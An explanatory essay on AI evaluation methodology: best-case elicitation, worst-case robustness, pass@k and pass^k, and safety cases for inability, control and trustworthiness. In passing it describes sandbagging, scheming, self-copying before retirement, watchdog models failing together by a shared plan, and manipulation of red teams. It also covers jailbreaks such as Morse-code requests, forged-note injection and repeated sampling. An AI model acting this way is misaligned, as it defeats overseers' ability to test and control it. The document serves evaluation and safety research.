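# Best-case elicitation and worst-case robustness in AI evaluations

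## What do best-case and worst-case evaluations measure?

An AI evaluation tests an AI system under conditions that the tester chooses. The tester gives the system tasks or situations, records what it does, scores each result by a fixed rule and reports a number. Developers, governments and outside researchers use that number as evidence for claims about the system, such as that it can write working software or that it will not help a stranger build a weapon. Most systems tested today are large language models, which take in and produce text, or agents, which are language models with added software that turns their text into actions such as searching the web or changing a database entry.

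Test conditions greatly affect the result, and testers choose them for different purposes. In a best-case evaluation, the tester helps the model perform as well as it can by providing clear instructions, good tools and perhaps many attempts. The result is evidence of what the model could do for someone who made the same effort. In a worst-case evaluation, the tester looks for the situation in which the model behaves worst, often by acting as an attacker. The result is evidence of how far anyone can rely on the model's good behaviour. People cite both kinds of test when arguing that a model is safe, and a reader who mistakes one for the other can reach a false conclusion.

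A *context* is everything a model receives in one use or test: instructions, documents, tools, earlier turns of the conversation, and the number of tries it gets. The *allowed set* is the range of contexts, and sometimes of changes to the model, that a claim about the model covers. It might be all text prompts, or the much larger set that also includes retraining by whoever holds the model. The boundary between a model and its context is partly a matter of convention. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) count only the trained function as the model, and treat the sampling procedure, the developer's standing instructions and any filters as conditions of the test. They treat a retrained model as a new model, although if very little retraining was enough to produce a skill, that is indirect evidence that the old model already had it.

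A *capability* is what a model can do under conditions arranged to bring it out. A *propensity* is what it tends to do in a stated range of contexts when nobody is pushing it to its limit. A model can easily have a capability without a propensity to use it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, give the example of a model that knows how to instruct somebody in developing a bioweapon but refrains from doing so. *Elicitation* means bringing out a model's best performance through prompting, tools, more compute, repeated tries or further training. *Safeguards* are measures, such as refusal training and filters, that developers use to try to stop a deployed model from giving harmful help.

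### Three scores for one model

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same context can produce different behaviour on different runs. Given some behaviour and a rule for recognising it, let $p(c)$ be the probability that the model shows that behaviour in context $c$, and let $A$ be the set of allowed contexts. The best-case score is the highest $p(c)$ in $A$ when the behaviour is success at a task, and the worst-case score is the lowest $p(c)$ in $A$ when the behaviour is acting acceptably. The average-case score also requires a distribution $D$ that gives each context a weight.

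$$\text{best} = \max_{c \in A} p_{\text{success}}(c), \qquad \text{worst} = \min_{c \in A} p_{\text{acceptable}}(c), \qquad \text{average} = \sum_{c \in A} D(c)\,p(c)$$

When the set is as large as "all text prompts", nobody can compute the maximum or minimum, so testers can only search for them.

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. The agent is scored on whether it settles each request according to the shop's rules. In this example, doing so can count as both success and acceptable conduct. The figures are invented.

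| Context | Share of use | $p(c)$ |
|---|---|---|
| A plain request | 90% | 0.80 |
| A plain request, with the relevant rules and two solved cases in the instructions | 5% | 0.97 |
| A long, rambling request that mixes up three orders | 4% | 0.60 |
| A request with a forged note in which a manager waives the rules | 1% | 0.02 |

The best-case score is 0.97, the worst-case score is 0.02 and the average, weighted by use, is 0.79. The weights affect only the average, which drops to 0.60 if the four contexts count equally. If the tester removes the forged note from the allowed set because the shop's website blocks attachments, the worst-case score rises from 0.02 to 0.60, while the average changes by only about 0.01. These scores therefore mean little unless the tester states the distribution used for the average and the allowed set used for the best and worst cases.

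In the refund table, the same behaviour counted as both successful and acceptable. With dangerous requests, success and acceptability usually differ. Harding and Sharadin cite a test of hostile prompts by Zou and colleagues (2023), who counted an attack as successful whenever the model made a reasonable attempt at the forbidden behaviour, because models vary in whether, for example, their instructions for an explosive device would be correct. A model that readily gives out a recipe that would never work has a very bad worst-case score for refusing and a low best-case score for making explosives, so neither score can replace the other, even when the prompts are the same.

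### The same contrast over repeated runs

A similar gap appears when a model repeats a task within a single context. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, an early programming model from OpenAI, on 164 hand-written problems. Each problem had unit tests, which are small checks that run the code and compare its output with the right answer. A programmer with such tests can generate many attempts and keep one that works, so Chen and colleagues scored the model by pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Kulal and colleagues had used this metric in 2019.

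Customer service is a different sort of work, since a shop cannot hold the same conversation with a customer eight times and keep the best one. For that setting Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed pass^k ("pass hat k"), the probability that all $k$ tries succeed. Their benchmark puts an agent in conversation with a simulated customer of a shop or an airline, and the agent passes if the company's database ends in the one correct state and its replies contain the required information. From $n$ runs of a task with $c$ successes, the estimators are

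$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

which the tester then averages over tasks. The fraction on the left is the chance that $k$ runs, drawn without replacement from the $n$, are all failures; the one on the right is the chance that they are all successes. With 3 successes in 10 runs and $k = 2$, pass@2 comes to $1 - 21/45$, or 53%, and pass^2 to $3/45$, or 7%. It is tempting to plug the observed success rate of 0.3 straight into $1-(1-p)^k$ and $p^k$. That gives 51% and 9%, and the error is systematic: on average the shortcut understates pass@k and overstates pass^k.

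Both estimators rely on the runs being exchangeable. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), this holds when earlier runs change nothing for later ones. If an agent cancels an order on its first run, the second run starts from a different state unless the tester resets the database.

The gap between pass@k and pass^k depends on whether a model fails occasionally on every task or consistently on some tasks. Suppose model A solves every task half the time, and model B always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. Both average 50% on a single try. At $k = 5$, A has a pass@5 of $1 - (1/2)^5$, about 97%, and a pass^5 of $(1/2)^5$, about 3%, while B scores 50% on both. Someone who can check answers and try again should much prefer A, but someone who has to decide in advance which tasks to hand over should prefer B, provided they can tell which half it solves.

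Real models fall between these extremes. When Yao and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2024, it solved about 61% of the shop tasks on one try and about 25% of them eight times out of eight. If it had had the same 61% chance on every task, the second figure would have been about 2%, so a good part of its success must have come from tasks it solved nearly every time. Agents in 2026 still show the gap. On one group of 48 tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage data analysis, the model GLM-5.3-Flash solved 54% at least once in three attempts and 31% all three times. On another group, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored the same on both metrics, like model B. Three attempts per task give only a rough estimate of either metric. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, ran each of its 507 tasks 20 times.

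Chen and colleagues note that pass@k amounts to scoring the best of $k$ samples, as picked by an oracle that already knows the unit tests. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample and 70.2% with a hundred, but a user gets the higher rate only if they can recognise a working answer. A version further trained on standalone functions solved 37.7% with one sample. With a hundred samples, it solved 77.5% when the unit tests made the choice and 44.5% when the chosen sample was the one with the highest average probability under the model. The best settings also depend on $k$. For one of the smaller models, Chen and colleagues found that a low sampling temperature (little randomness) was best for one sample and a high one for a hundred, because variety helps when only one sample has to be correct.

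A high pass^k doesn't guarantee a good worst-case score. Repeating a τ-bench task varies the model's random choices and the simulated customer's wording, but not the customer's request. The shop's agent might handle a plain request correctly a thousand times in a row and still be fooled by the forged manager's note almost every time. Repetition also helps an attacker who is trying to elicit harmful behaviour. If a model refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time in some context, and the runs are independent, the chance that it refuses a hundred times in a row is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, so someone who can ask a hundred times has about a 63% chance of getting the model to comply at least once.

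### Maximum and typical performance in people

Psychologists faced a version of this problem when testing people. In 1949, and again in 1960, Lee Cronbach distinguished tests of maximum performance, in which candidates try to get the highest score they can, from tests of typical performance, which investigate "not what the person can do but what he does" (quoted in Klehe and Latham, 2008, *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*). The Institute of Medicine's *Psychological Testing in the Service of Disability Determination* (2015) still counts this among the most common distinctions between tests. It classes intelligence tests as tests of maximum performance, and measures of personality, interests and attitudes as tests of typical performance.

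Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli applied the idea to job performance in 1988 and set out the conditions for each. People show their maximum performance when they know they are being evaluated, accept an instruction to do their best, and have to keep it up only for a short time. They show their typical performance when they are hardly aware of being observed, have not been told to do their best, and are observed for long enough that their effort can drop. The difference is one of degree. According to this theory, a short, watched test raises everyone's motivation to a high level, so the remaining differences in performance come from ability.

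The evidence mostly supports this. In *Working Hard and Working Smart* (2007), Klehe and Anderson had 138 participants spend an hour and a half looking up hardware prices online, a task they chose partly because it was tiring. Under maximum conditions, effort rose, and performance depended less on motivation and more on ability. Klehe and Latham studied 167 business students whose classmates rated their teamwork over the term, to measure typical performance, and over five days, to measure maximum performance. Ability and motivation both predicted the typical ratings, but only ability predicted the maximum ratings. *The Relationship Between Typical And Maximum Performance*, a 2012 meta-analysis by Beus and Whitman, confirmed that ability correlates more strongly with maximum than with typical performance. Sackett complained in 2007 that few studies had compared the two using the same task,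 measure and period, so the size of the gap is less certain than its existence.

AI models, like people, may rank differently by their maximum than by their average. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* gives an example in which one person is talkative and assertive most days and another only moderately so, yet the second can outdo the first when given enough reason. An evaluator who compares two models only at their best learns little about which will show more of a given behavior in daily use.

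The parallel has limits. Telling a person to try hard, and watching them, does much to bring out their maximum performance. With a model, the evaluator has to find the right prompt, tools or training, and may not know what was missed. Testers of people also slip in short "performance validity" measures to check that the examinee is trying. The corresponding worry about models is *sandbagging*, deliberate underperformance on a test. Neither of Cronbach's categories is a worst-case test, since typical performance is an average over ordinary days. An employer can learn little from a shop assistant's everyday manner about what she would do for a large bribe.

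### What it takes to have a capability

The word "can" seems less clear when applied to models than to people, and the philosophers Harding and Sharadin try to define it. They begin with the account they think most practitioners hold, which is that a model can do X if, under some background conditions, it reliably does X across a range of relevant tasks. This is close to a best-case score with a pass mark. The evaluator searches over prompts, sampling settings and the like, and poor results under other settings do not count against the model, just as failing in bad light does not show that an expert cannot tell a Ming vase from a forgery.

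The word "reliably" is there to exclude luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program, UNIFORM, that ignores its input and picks every word-piece at random. It has some tiny chance of producing any text, including a proof or a working virus, but nobody would say that it is able to write either. How reliable a model has to be is harder to settle. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two cut-offs on a model's probability of solving a task. Below the first, which is near zero, success is practically impossible. Above the second, the ability is stable and no longer a matter of lucky guesses. Much of what matters for safety lies between the two. One of the problems that Chen and colleagues print had a success probability of 0.005 per sample, and even that gives a 39% chance of at least one working program in a hundred independent tries. Harding and Sharadin write that the threshold depends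 on the capability, and that for some harmful capabilities a single situation in which the model does the thing may be cause for concern.

Harding and Sharadin's main objection to the common account is that it counts coincidental success as ability. A model told to output 57 whatever the question will reliably answer 23 + 34 correctly without adding anything. McCoy and colleagues found a similar flaw in real tests in 2019. The language model BERT scored well on tests of logical inference largely by using shortcuts, such as assuming that a conclusion follows if it shares enough words with the premises, and it did worse on examples where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer. To exclude such cases, Harding and Sharadin say a model is able to do X if, in some background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X *when it tries to*. "Trying" means that aiming at X is the best explanation of the output,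 and doesn't imply that the model has a will. They test for this behaviourally by altering the input. If the model is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change its answer, but changing "plus" to "the sum of" should not. The evaluator discards the responses that fail this check and computes the success rate on the rest.

The added condition splits $p(c)$ in two. Let $a(c)$ be the probability that the model attempts the task in context $c$, and $s(c)$ the probability that it succeeds given that it attempts. If only genuine attempts count as successes, then

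$$p(c) = a(c)\,s(c).$$

Suppose a model attempts a forbidden task 1% of the time under an ordinary prompt and 80% of the time under a hostile one, and succeeds in 90% of its attempts either way. Its measured success rate is 0.9% under the ordinary prompt and 72% under the hostile one, though its competence is the same. Harding and Sharadin interpret refusal training as leaving most capabilities unchanged while making the model less likely to try. The attempt rate $a(c)$ is a propensity, and they recommend that evaluators measure and report it separately when the question is how often a model will do something in practice.

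This division is useful, but it handles extreme cases poorly. If refusal training worked so well that no prompt could produce an attempt, most people would say that the model had lost the ability. The definition might still credit the model with it, because "if it tried, it would succeed" could remain true. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge this problem, which is related to an old objection to such analyses of human ability. They suggest also requiring that some suitable action be practically available to the model, meaning that the action is probable enough. The division is also hard to apply when a model rarely attempts a task, because few responses pass the check and an estimate of $s(c)$ from a handful of attempts is weak evidence.

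### Why "can" and "will" need different tests

A claim's *quantifier* specifies whether it holds for some, most or all members of the allowed set. "This model can do X" has the quantifier "some". One context in which the model does X reliably is enough to establish it, however much effort the evaluator spends finding that context. "This model will usually do X" is about most contexts, weighted by how often they arise, and "This model will never do X" is about all of them. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) draws a similar distinction, for capabilities only, between claims that a capability is absent from a model, partially present and robustly present. A single striking success refutes the claim that a capability is absent but provides almost no evidence that it is robustly present.

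Testing whether a system can do something therefore requires a different procedure from testing whether it usually will. To show that it can, an evaluator may discard every failed prompt and report the best one. To estimate what it usually does, the evaluator has to fix the range of contexts beforehand and count every result, because choosing prompts by their results would bias the estimate. In the refund example, the 0.97 obtained with solved cases in the instructions is good evidence that the agent can apply the rules, but a poor forecast of how it will treat the next customer. In a capability test, the evaluator would also like safeguards removed, since a refusal conceals whether the model could have done the task. In a test of how the product will behave, they have to stay on. Harding and Sharadin consider a filter that catches every harmful output. The model behind it keeps its general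 ability to produce such outputs, but the model and filter together lack that ability, so the answer to "can it do this?" depends on which system the question is about.

Tests of "will" also depend on how closely the test resembles ordinary use. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young raise this objection to the common practice of describing a situation to a model in a few lines and asking what it would do. In their example, a model reads in a questionnaire that its weights will be retired tomorrow and that it has an opportunity to copy itself, and is then asked whether it will. An agent inside a company would have to piece together the same facts from one email about an upgrade, among lunch plans, chat messages and a fire-safety policy, and then act through tools rather than choose between offered answers. Inferring the agent's conduct from the questionnaire assumes that answers carry over to a model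 with tools and memory, and from described situations to real ones. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young consider this an open empirical question and call their own evidence preliminary, but it seems right to expect anyone who cites such a score as a propensity to give some reason to think that it carries over. A best-case test needs no such justification, because its contexts only have to lie within the allowed set, however unlike ordinary use they are.

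## Which safety claim needs which kind of test?

Calling a model safe may mean that it cannot do something dangerous, or only that it seldom does so in normal use, and good evidence for one of these claims can be poor evidence for the other. The table lists five common claims about a model and some action X. Each claim's quantifier largely determines what a tester has to do to support it.

| Claim | Quantifier | What confirms it | What refutes it |
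|---|---|---|---|
| "The model can do X" | Some allowed context | One context in which it reliably does X | No list of failures, unless the list covers every allowed context |
| "The model cannot do X" | All allowed contexts, often including retraining | No list of failures, unless the list covers every allowed context | One context in which it does X |
| "The model does X reliably" | Most contexts, under a stated distribution | A high success rate on contexts drawn from that distribution | A low success rate on such contexts; one failure is not enough |
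| "No attacker can make the deployed system do X" | All contexts an attacker can reach | No list of failed attacks, unless the list covers every attack | One attack that works |
| "Harm in ordinary use is rare" | Most contexts, weighted by use | A low rate of harm in a large sample of use | A rate above the agreed limit; one case is not enough |

Failures alone cannot prove that a model is unable to do X, because an untried prompt might still work. If a tester tries 500 prompts without success and prompt 501 then works repeatedly, the model can do X, and the earlier failures no longer matter. The same logic applies to attacks. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions to people who asked in Morse code, a weakness discovered only after its release. No number of refusals in plain English would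 have revealed it.

The exception is when the set of allowed inputs is small enough to check completely. If the shop's refund form had twelve fixed options and no free text, the shop could run each option many times and be fairly sure which was worst. It couldn't do this if customers could type whatever they liked.

Failed attempts to produce X provide some evidence of safety, but how much depends on how the tester chose them. If X never appears in a random sample of ordinary requests, the tester can put an upper limit on how often it happens in ordinary use, and a larger sample lowers that limit. A failed search for the worst prompt is mainly evidence about what similar searches would find. A lack of proof that a system is safe does not prove that it is dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that gaps in evaluation create uncertainty and do not show that a hidden capability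 exists.

A single success proves little more than that an attack can succeed. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), Opus 4.8 resisted 89% of attempts under the family of attacks that worked best against it. That is a respectable rate, but the remaining attempts succeeded, which refutes the claim that no attacker can.

### Rule-out and robustness claims have the same form

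A *rule-out claim* is a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability even under strong elicitation. A *robustness claim*, as the term is used here, is a claim that a deployed system behaves acceptably whatever an attacker gives it. (Usage varies: Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, warn that what one team calls a robustness claim may differ substantially from another's.) The two sound like opposites, since the first concerns a model at its best and the second a system at its worst. But the worst-case score is the lowest probability of acceptable behaviour, and

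$$\min_{c \in A} p_{\text{acceptable}}(c) = 1 - \max_{c \in A} p_{\text{unacceptable}}(c),$$

so to say that the lowest probability of good behaviour is high is to say that the highest probability of bad behaviour is low. With $\varepsilon$ for the largest probability that a claim tolerates, the two claims become

$$\underbrace{\max_{c \in A_{\text{elicit}}} p_{\text{success at X}}(c) \le \varepsilon}_{\text{rule-out: model without safeguards}} \qquad \underbrace{\max_{c \in A_{\text{attack}}} p_{\text{harmful help with X}}(c) \le \varepsilon'}_{\text{robustness: system with safeguards}}$$

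Best-case elicitation and worst-case robustness tests both check the claim that the maximum probability of a harmful result over an allowed set is low. They differ in what the tester scores, which set the tester searches and whether the safeguards are on.

Scoring matters because knowing something dangerous, agreeing to help and giving help that works are separate things. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve commercial models in chemistry and biology. They measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions, defence with an automated attacker that pressed the model over several turns, and harm by how usable the answers were when the model complied. Across models, the three measures correlated only weakly to moderately (0.33 to 0.56), though these estimates are rough with only twelve models. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in defence, and the models that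 resisted best did not give less usable answers when they complied. The AI judge also gave scores about 18 to 24 points higher than human experts on a 100-point scale, so Jin and colleagues use it to rank models and not to measure absolute risk.

The sets differ because the claims concern different people. A rule-out claim usually has to cover retraining, since someone might steal the model or the developer might publish its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. A robustness claim about a chat service may cover only what a customer can type. For rule-out tests, testers often remove the safeguards by using a *helpful-only model*, a version trained to follow instructions without refusing. Robustness tests keep the safeguards on. Jin and colleagues found that, for one system, filters outside the model silently blocked 78.6% of responses, a result that describes the service but doesn't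 measure what the model knows.

The rule-out claim implies the robustness claim if the elicitation set includes everything an attacker could do, removing the safeguards never makes success less likely, and both tests count only real success at X. Under these conditions, an attacker's highest success rate cannot exceed the evaluator's. For example, if a model cannot design a working nerve agent under any elicitation, no attacker can get it to design one. The implication fails if the finished product has tools that the tested version lacked. It also fails if the attack test counts compliance instead of success, because a model may comply with a request that it is incapable of fulfilling.

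A system can refuse every dangerous request and still contain a very capable model, so strong refusals never show that the model lacks dangerous capabilities. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) explain what each combination of capability and refusal implies for release. A model that shows no dangerous capability and refuses dangerous requests is probably safe both to offer as a service and to publish. If it shows no dangerous capability but complies with dangerous requests, it may be safe for now, though the developer needs better safeguards before the next, more capable model. A model with dangerous capability and strong refusals may be acceptable in a restricted service but should not be published, and one with dangerous capability and weak refusals needs stronger safeguards before any release. To tell which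 case applies, a developer has to test the model both with and without safeguards.

### Which way a weak search errs

Nobody can search the whole of a large allowed set. A tester tries some part of it, $T$, and reports the highest value found there. Because $T$ lies inside $A$,

$$\max_{c \in T} p(c) \;\le\; \max_{c \in A} p(c).$$

The true maximum can be higher than the reported one if the tester missed something, but it can't be lower. This holds for the true probabilities. An estimate from a few runs can be too high by luck, which the tester can check by running the best prompt again. Too little search therefore biases the results towards "safe" for both rule-out and robustness claims. Bowen and colleagues accordingly describe tests with safeguards on, and safety evaluations generally, as giving only a lower bound on the possible harm.

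When a claim is about useful ability, a weak search makes the model look less capable than it is. Suppose a model can break into 60% of a set of practice servers when it has the right tools, but a hurried tester gets it to break into only 10%. A security company that wants a model to probe its own network concludes that this one isn't worth buying, and a safety team concludes that it poses little threat. Both have underestimated the model, but the company has lost a useful tool, while the safety team may have released a model that can break into other people's servers.

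When a customer underestimates a model's usefulness because of a poor prompt, the mistake tends not to last, because the developer wants the sale and will show the customer a better prompt. When a test underestimates a dangerous capability, the developer has less reason to look further, and the person who eventually finds the better prompt may be a criminal. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives confirmation bias and conflicting incentives as reasons for outsiders to review a developer's safety argument. These problems seem most serious when a less thorough test gives the developer a more welcome result.

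How thoroughly evaluators must search for a model's maximum capability depends on the threat. For misuse, they need to search better than the likely attackers, which they can do without finding the true maximum. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that evaluators may be able to justify a claim to have done this, because they have advantages the public lacks, such as a helpful-only model and the ability to retrain it. When the concern is that a model might cause harm on its own initiative, there is no human searcher to outdo. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators then have to get close to the model's true limit, but see no way at present to justify a claim to have done so.

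A poorly chosen task can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Evaluators cannot ask a model to build a real bioweapon, so they use *proxy tasks*, safer tasks that stand in for the dangerous one, such as answering questions about biology. A model may pass these and still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports Righetti's view that a model that fails such a test is likely to be safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Failure suggests safety only if the evaluators elicited well and the dangerous task requires the tested skill. Barnett and Thiergart doubt the second condition for autonomous AI, which might find a route to the same harm that no human would take.

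Tests alone cannot prove that a model is not dangerous, so it matters a great deal who bears the burden of proof. *International Agreements on AI Safety* contrasts Righetti, who assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, with Miotti and Wasil, who want developers to provide affirmative evidence of safety, as firms in other high-risk sectors do. Under Righetti's assumption, a weak search for danger leads to release, whereas requiring developers to show that their search was good enough makes a weak search count against release and gives them more reason to search well. This seems a strong argument for Miotti and Wasil's position when the potential harm is severe. For minor harms, the effort of proving a negative could easily outweigh the benefit.

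### Where these claims appear in safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts it to AI catastrophes and sorts the possible arguments into four types, illustrated with a diamond that a robber might steal. One could argue that the diamond is safe because the robber is an infant (*inability*), is in jail (*control*), or doesn't steal (*trustworthiness*), or because the head of the security firm says it is secure (*deference*).

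An inability argument rests on a rule-out claim. A control argument has the form of a robustness claim, except that the attacker may be the AI system itself or a user. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) defines both as claims that the system is not capable of X, "even absent any safeguards" for inability and "given existing safeguards" for control. Clymer and colleagues recommend that both arguments use a *red team*, a group whose job is to find ways to cause the harm, and that the developer show the red team is good enough compared with the people or systems that might actually try to cause it. A red team that misses the best method makes either argument look stronger than it is, so Clymer and colleagues want a margin of safety, with the system failing even at easier versions of the dangerous task.

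A trustworthiness argument is that the system won't cause the harm even though it could. Read strictly, this is a claim about every input the system will meet. Clymer and colleagues consider it practically impossible to show that every system in a large population will always behave, because some rare input may make one misbehave. They suggest weakening the claim. If two watchdog models check everything an agent does, disaster requires all three to fail together. If each failed independently on one input in a thousand, they would all fail on one in a billion, and a tester can measure a failure rate of one in a thousand. The developer still has to rule out causes that would make the models fail together, such as a trick that fools all of them or a plan by the models to wait for an opportunity. This turns part of the worst-case claim into an average-case claim about ordinary failures and leaves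 a smaller worst-case claim about shared failures.

Deferring to a credible AI adviser doesn't avoid the problem either. The adviser may vouch for another system, but someone has to establish that the adviser is honest and competent, which is itself a claim about trustworthiness.

Developers have tended to rely on inability because it is the best understood. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that this would work only until models crossed dangerous thresholds. In 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were close to its high-risk threshold, and Anthropic activated its stricter ASL-3 safeguards for a new model. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) extends the prediction to control, arguing that once a system is as good as human experts at manipulating people, a human red team can no longer claim that its own attacks are at least as good as the system's. On this view, developers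 will eventually have to depend on trustworthiness, which has the least developed methods.

An inability claim is unclear unless it specifies the scored result and the set $A$, and one published case fully specified neither. Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm through *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It said that severe harm would require both the stealth of a top human expert and at least a basic awareness of the model's own situation, and that tests showed the model did not have both. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* praised the case's clarity, but its reviewers could not tell what "severe harm" meant, whether "the AI model" included tools, memory and filters, or whether "internal deployment" covered all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

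The reviewers also disputed that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in under an hour. Neither required stealth. Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike outage exceeds it. If severe harm can come from a single bad change that people approve without close scrutiny, a model's failure on stealth tests does not show that it is unable to cause such harm.

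In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make a broader objection, that AI safety cases mostly argue that a finished system is safe because testers could not find a problem. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because they don't crash in tests. This matters for any claim that something holds in all cases. A developer that filters weapons-related material out of the training data has a reason to expect the model to lack that knowledge, and this reason doesn't depend on a list of prompts that failed to elicit it. The reason is only partial because, as Feakins and colleagues accept, nobody can fully clean data on that scale.

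### Should the standard be the worst case or the average?

Even someone who cares only about expected harm, which is an average, has a reason to use worst-case tests that search deliberately for rare, severe failures. Suppose a service with a million uses a day has two faults. One costs £100 and occurs once in ten thousand uses. The other costs £10 million and occurs once in a billion. Each has an expected cost of £10,000 a day. A day's records will contain about a hundred cases of the first fault, but on 999 days out of 1,000 they will contain none of the second. An evaluator who samples a day of ordinary use can therefore measure the first fault well but will almost certainly report the second's cost as zero.

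Hostile users add another reason, because they can see what worked and send more of it. This changes the distribution of requests, so an average over past requests is a poor forecast of future performance. The refund agent from the previous section almost always gives in to a forged manager's note, but such notes make up only 1% of requests, and the agent's average score is 0.79. If more users learn that the trick works and forged notes rise to 30% of requests, the average falls to about 0.57 without any change in the agent.

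Average-case standards are well justified where mistakes are small and reversible. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes the case in *low stakes alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes when no small group of decisions matters much by itself. Only the system's average performance matters then, measured over a period far longer than its developers need to collect new data and retrain it. If the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the losses become large.

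Christiano makes this precise. Let $\rho$ be the most that any single decision can cost compared with the best alternative, assuming that the system behaves well afterwards. Let $k$ be the delay, counted in decisions, before the system can learn from what happened, and let $T$ be the total number of decisions. The goal is for the total loss, relative to a system that always decides well, to be at most of order

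$$\rho\, k\, \sqrt{T}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{\rho\, k}{\sqrt{T}} \ \text{per decision.}$$

If a wrong refund costs the shop at most £50 and the agent can learn after 100 decisions, then over a hundred million decisions the bound is about 50p per decision, ignoring a constant factor. The important quantity is $\rho k$, the total damage the system could do before anyone can retrain it. A good average is enough when $\rho k$ is small compared with everything at stake. The bound is worthless when a single decision could destroy most of what is at stake, because no later decisions can make up for it.

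On this account, the presence of attackers does not by itself call for a worst-case standard. The argument does not depend on the mix of requests staying the same, so a shop that caps each refund and updates its agent promptly could tolerate some fraud and still judge the agent by its average performance. A worst-case standard is needed when attackers can also do a lot of damage before anyone responds. It is also needed when an accident would be irreversible, even if nobody is hostile.

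The mathematical guarantee holds for a simple class of learning problems (those with convex losses), and Christiano offers only informal reasons to expect something similar from neural networks. He also warns that a low-stakes world could still deteriorate through many small steps that people fail to understand, so a good average score protects us only if the scoring detects harm when it occurs.

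A product that seems low-stakes may need to meet the other standard if it is used heavily enough. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests with no tricks added. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most predictable answer to each request, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, it responded harmfully at least once to 74%. Qwen2.5-7B went from the same 1.6% to 64%, so the difference between the two models appeared only with repeated sampling. Because all the requests were harmful, these figures do not measure how often ordinary users encounter harmful responses. They do show why a claim that failures are rare should include a rate. At a million requests a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens about once a day, which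 may be acceptable if the failure is a rude reply but not if it is a working weapon design.

### Limiting the worst case

Critics of worst-case standards are right that no useful system could meet one that sets no limits on what a tester may do. If the tester may use any text as a prompt, one possible prompt contains a bomb recipe and asks the model to copy it. The maximum probability of harmful text is then close to one for almost any model that can follow instructions, even though the person asking learns nothing. If the tester may retrain the model without limit, "this model cannot do X" is false whenever training could teach X, so the claim no longer distinguishes a harmless model from a dangerous one.

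Majumdar (2026) makes the objection more formally in *The Relativity of AGI*, arguing that claims of general ability or robustness are undefined, rather than false, until someone states the tasks, their distribution and the resources available. He also proves that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can destroy such a property. The practical effect depends on what "small" means. If a change replaces 1% of the tasks, the average of a score between 0 and 1 can move by at most 0.01. If it alters every task slightly, the average can fall sharply, because each altered task may be just beyond what the system can handle. Attackers make this second kind of change when they reword their requests. Majumdar's result therefore counts against averages too, and the remedy in both cases is to state what the claim covers.

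Severity raises a similar problem. Safety engineers rate a risk by combining its probability with its severity, and Feakins and colleagues note that the severity of human extinction looks infinite, so even a negligible probability would rule out any deployment. They recommend the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a developer may stop reducing a risk once the cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This principle helps only if someone has first put a finite value on the harm, since no cost is disproportionate to an infinite benefit. Clymer and colleagues' 2024 framework instead borrows a table from civil aviation in which worse outcomes have lower acceptable probabilities. In effect, it sets a smaller $\varepsilon$ for a worse X, which keeps the standard strict without requiring the probability to be zero.

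Developers can also limit a safety claim to attackers with limited resources. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures how much compute an attack needs, so that a developer can claim that attacks below that amount won't succeed. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) build their argument around a novice with less than $30,000, who counts as making an attempt only after spending more than two weeks on it. They assume that the model would help this novice if it had no safeguards, so they can't argue that it is incapable of helping. A paid red team tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests while the developer records how long each answer takes to get. The developer combines these times with experts' estimates of how long novices would persist, and calculates how much harm to expect with and without the AI assistant.

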